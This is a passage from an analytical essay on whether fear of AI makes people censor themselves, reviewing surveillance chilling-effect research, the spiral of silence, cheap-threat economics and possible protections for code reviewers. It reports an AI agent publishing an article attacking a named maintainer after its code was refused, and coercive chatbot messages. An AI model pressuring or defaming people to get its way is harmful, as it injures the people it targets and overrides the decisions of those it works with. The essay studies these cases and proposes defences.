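Research on government surveillance comes closest to measuring such silence. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about internet monitoring by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then avoided reading about terrorism. He counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%.

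An average can fall because a website is losing readers, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. The second line began more than 30% below the end of the first. Wars in Gaza had twice caused huge surges in views of the article on Hamas, and excluding that article, the drop was just under 25%. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the leaks, but fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

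But English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views at the same time, which leaves a drop of about ten percentage points that fear might explain. An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms.

Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He takes this as a sign that surveillance would deter people, but the average is below the midpoint, so the evidence looks fairly weak.

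*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, points out that Penney counted only visits from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain a gradual decline in the visits counted, but not a sudden one.

A more damaging objection concerns the timing. In a lawsuit by Wikipedia's parent foundation against the NSA, the Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to answer Penney's evidence. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) showed that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before anyone had heard of the leaks. Salzberg suggests that the Boston Marathon bombing that April may have caused the peak. He also found no long-term decline in data that ran to 2018. He was working for one side in the case, but that doesn't change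 when views peaked and fell. Some of the drop that Penney attributed to Snowden may have happened because readers lost interest in the bombing.

Later studies are just as mixed. According to *Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (2022), Xie, Johnson and Gomez found in 2019 that the effect wasn't consistent across Wikipedia's language editions. The best experiment is Festic, Büchi and colleagues' *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), which followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. At each of 19 prompts, participants were randomly assigned to receive or not receive an account of how companies and governments collect people's data. They felt less comfortable searching for information, giving opinions and disclosing personal details when their exposure was higher than usual. But those with more exposure over the whole six weeks weren't reliably less comfortable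 than those with less. The experiment also measured how comfortable people felt, and people can still post when they feel uneasy.

A real threat can even make people more active. Festic and colleagues summarise a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong before and after its national security law. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, and this fear led them to guard their privacy more closely and take more part in politics on Facebook. A study cited in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) found that other Hong Kong users deleted old posts or closed their Twitter accounts. The first study relied on people's own reports and the second on their account activity, so both findings could be true of different people.

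### What carries over to AI

People can hold back after learning that someone may be keeping a record, which is roughly what happened to Yitz. But the measured effects are modest and disputed, even though the watcher was a government that could imprison people. It would be surprising if a chatbot that can't punish anyone had a larger effect.

A personal threat may influence people more than a general one. Daymude and colleagues describe a 2017 survey by Penney in which people were more likely to censor themselves after a personal legal threat than after learning that a law restricted what they could say. If the same holds for AI, an article attacking a named maintainer should worry other maintainers more than Roko's argument worries the public.

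Nobody seems to have tested this with Penney's method, but researchers could, because GitHub keeps a public record of requests. They could compare the share of AI agents' requests that maintainers accepted before and after February 2026, using requests from humans as a control. They would also have to allow for changes in the quality of the agents' code, since maintainers might accept more requests because the code had improved rather than because they were afraid.

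They should also look for praise given out of fear, not only for missing criticism. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) defines self-censorship as withholding or falsifying what one would say, for fear of repercussions. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2025) explains the phenomenon as conformity. Frightened people may say what they think the powerful want to hear, so a study that counted only deleted complaints would miss anyone who replaced a complaint with praise.

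### How one person's silence spreads

Someone who doesn't fear AI can still keep quiet because others are keeping quiet. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the spiral of silence in 1974. People dislike being alone in an opinion, so they look at what others are saying before they speak. Each person who keeps quiet makes the opinion seem rarer, which gives others who hold it a reason to keep quiet too.

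The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a group's behavior can depend on one person. Suppose ten programmers all think their project should refuse code from AI agents. Anna will say so whatever the others do. Ben will speak once one person has, Carol once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. When Anna objects, Ben joins her, then Carol, and soon all ten have objected. If an agent frightens Anna into silence, nobody speaks, and a newcomer would wrongly conclude that nobody on the project opposes code from AI agents.

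In this example, one person was afraid of the AI, and the other nine were afraid only of being the one who didn't go along. Surveying all ten about AI would therefore reveal almost no basilisk-style fear.

Public criticism of AI is so common that few people can think they are the only critics. The spiral is more likely in a small project, a company that builds AI, or a group whose members are attached to the same chatbot. One visible objection may be enough to break it, since everyone in the example was waiting for somebody else to object.

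### When an attack costs almost nothing

In the threat game from the discussion of Roko's basilisk, a threat was worth making when about one person in a hundred gave in, if the threatener gained a hundred times as much from each surrender as it lost by carrying out each punishment. Suppose an agent's operator gains $100 from getting a piece of code accepted. If a language model can write and publish the attack for a cent, only one person in ten thousand has to give in for the threat to be worth making.

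Committing in advance to refuse is less effective when threats are cheap to make. A blackmailer who has to spend time and money on each victim will leave people alone if they are known to refuse. An operator who pays a cent per victim has little reason to find out who will refuse, and can threaten everyone. Refusing still denies the attacker the $100, but it no longer prevents the attack.

It also removes the objection that punishing people afterwards would be a waste, which was fatal to Roko's argument. An agent's operator wastes almost nothing by carrying out a threat, and other maintainers can see the result.

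Resources also matter in the model that Daymude and colleagues built. An authority in their simulation wants to reduce dissent, but every punishment uses some of its resources, and harsher punishments use more. Each person decides how much to dissent based on how much they want to, how bold they are, and the risk of punishment. In one run with 100,000 simulated people, the authority began with little tolerance and little power to enforce its rules, and nearly everyone ignored it. Punishing them all would have taken too many resources, so it became more tolerant until it allowed everything. Then it slowly tightened the rules again, and the people who most wanted to dissent gradually held back more to stay within the limit, until they gave in.

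The simulated population could delay this by enduring punishment early on, which made harsher policies too burdensome for the authority. Attacks that take little effort would weaken this defence, but that is an inference. The model covers governments, companies and social networks that watch a population, and Daymude and colleagues didn't apply it to AI agents. An agent also can't see most of what people do or make its threats fully credible, and the model's authority must do both to silence everyone.

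Attacks that are very easy to produce may lose their effect as they become common. One machine-written denunciation of a programmer made international news in February 2026. If every maintainer had a dozen, employers and colleagues would stop reading them. Only attacks containing a true and damaging secret would still be effective, and an agent would have to find that secret first.

### Resistance and publicity

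What victims do next can also hurt the attacker. Shambaugh wrote four posts, and by Weiss's account the affair made matplotlib "a global phenomenon". Von Hagen, O'Brien, Roose and Lazar all spoke publicly about Bing's chatbot. In the companion app experiment, the most openly coercive message provoked the most reactance.

Even rare public resistance can make a threat unprofitable. Suppose one in a hundred people who refuse goes public, and the publicity costs the attacker $1,000. Each refusal then costs the attacker $10 on average, even if the threat cost almost nothing to write. If the attacker gains $100 from each person who yields, the attacker profits only when more than about 9% of people yield.

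There are two reasons not to rely on this. The known cases probably exaggerate how often people resist, because those who give in rarely say so. And publicity hurts only an attacker who has something to lose, so an anonymous operator may even welcome attention that would ruin a company.

### Who gains when the AI wants nothing

All of this can happen without an AI that wants to be feared. When an AI has no aims of its own, any leverage it has belongs to the people who run it or profit from it. The agent that complained about Shambaugh was probably just continuing its role, but if he had given in, its operator would have had code in a famous library. Similarly, the company that sells a companion app benefits from another minute of conversation, though the app itself does not.

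Some critics think the companies that build AI benefit most from these fears. An essay on the website Defector describes two Anthropic engineers who warned on Twitter that AI could kill everyone. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had quit, but the essay criticizes most people who make such predictions for continuing to build the technology. It argues that they want the public to stop asking whether to build AI and ask only how. In its view, Roko's basilisk works by the same trick, in which people imagine a future as if it were certain and then arrange their lives to suit it.

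Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are also building it. The Slow Panic's *Roko's Moral Life* says the basilisk distracts from harm that companies are already doing and could be held responsible for.

Roko's AI can punish people only if enough of them help to build it. A person who helps because they expect others to help therefore makes the threat more credible for everyone else. People who treat the AI's arrival as certain overlook the possibility that everyone refuses, in which case the AI would never exist and could not punish anyone.

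The claim that the fear serves AI companies is weaker, partly because it mixes the fear of extinction with the fear of being punished by an AI. A warning about extinction gives nobody a reason to placate an AI, so it doesn't help recruit people in the way that Roko's basilisk could. None of the eight cases involves anyone who joined or invested in an AI company to escape punishment.

Many people who warn of extinction also ask for something that would hurt AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence. On their book's website, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* answers "No" and adds that arguing about executives' schemes doesn't show whether the technology is dangerous. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with backing from Elon Musk, published an open letter calling for a halt to AI development. New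 Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports that critics still accused the institute and the signatories of fear-mongering. Musk, who signed the letter, made the accusation harder to dismiss by announcing his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

Some critics see even a call for a slowdown as advertising. When newspapers reported in 2026 that Anthropic had called for a pause, Bode described the coverage as free marketing in *Selling You The End Of The World*. He may be right about that announcement. But if racing ahead and asking to stop are both treated as self-promotion, nothing a company says could count against the theory that it is marketing itself. Better evidence is whether the company gives something up, as it does when it delays a profitable product or supports a law against its own plans, but not when it calls for a pause that binds nobody.

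### What could protect people

In the threat game, people can guard against threats by making it less likely that anyone yields, reducing what an attacker gains from one person's surrender, or making attacks harder to carry out.

A rule adopted before any dispute lets a reviewer refuse an AI agent's request without having to defend a personal judgement. It also shows everyone in the project that others object, which helps to prevent a spiral of silence. Matplotlib had such a rule and followed it, but the agent still attacked the reviewer in an article. The article, which 404 Media quotes, presented the refusal as the decision of "the reviewer, Scott Shambaugh". Nobody has compared projects that have rules with projects that don't, so the evidence is one success in a project with unusually supportive maintainers. Posting the refusal from the project's own account, with a link to the rule,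 would make the reviewer less of a personal target.

If an attacker has a 5% chance of frightening any one reviewer into approving a change, requiring two approvals cuts the chance of success to 0.25%, and requiring three cuts it to about 0.01%. This assumes that the reviewers decide independently. If they influence each other, frightening the most respected one may be enough. In the XZ Utils affair, leaving one tired person in charge was dangerous, but a group might not have caught Jia Tan either. Small projects often have only one maintainer, so they can't require several approvals.

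Academic journals commonly hide reviewers' names so that reviewers can criticise a paper without making an enemy of its author. Anonymity should also protect reviewers from AI agents, because an agent can't search for the past of someone it can't name. But it protects lazy and unfair reviewers too, and experienced programmers may still be recognisable by their style. No study appears to have tested either kind of review against pressure from an AI agent.

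If each agent had a traceable human owner, that owner could expect to answer for an attack and would have a reason to prevent it, or at least to stop it quickly. Shambaugh's case offers a rough comparison. Ars Technica, which had published the invented quotations under its own name, withdrew its article within two hours, while the agent's anonymous operator let the agent run for six days after the attack. This is only suggestive, since a news organisation and a hobbyist differ in many other ways. There seems to be no study of owner registration.

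Registration would do more to restrain careless people, such as the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh, than determined criminals, who would give false names or steal someone's account. The site where an agent acts would have to keep the record, because no single AI company would have a full record of an agent whose operator switches between models.

Publishing every owner's name could itself have a chilling effect, since some people have good reasons to write software anonymously. A compromise could work like car number plates, which let anyone report a dangerous driver but don't let a stranger look up where the driver lives.
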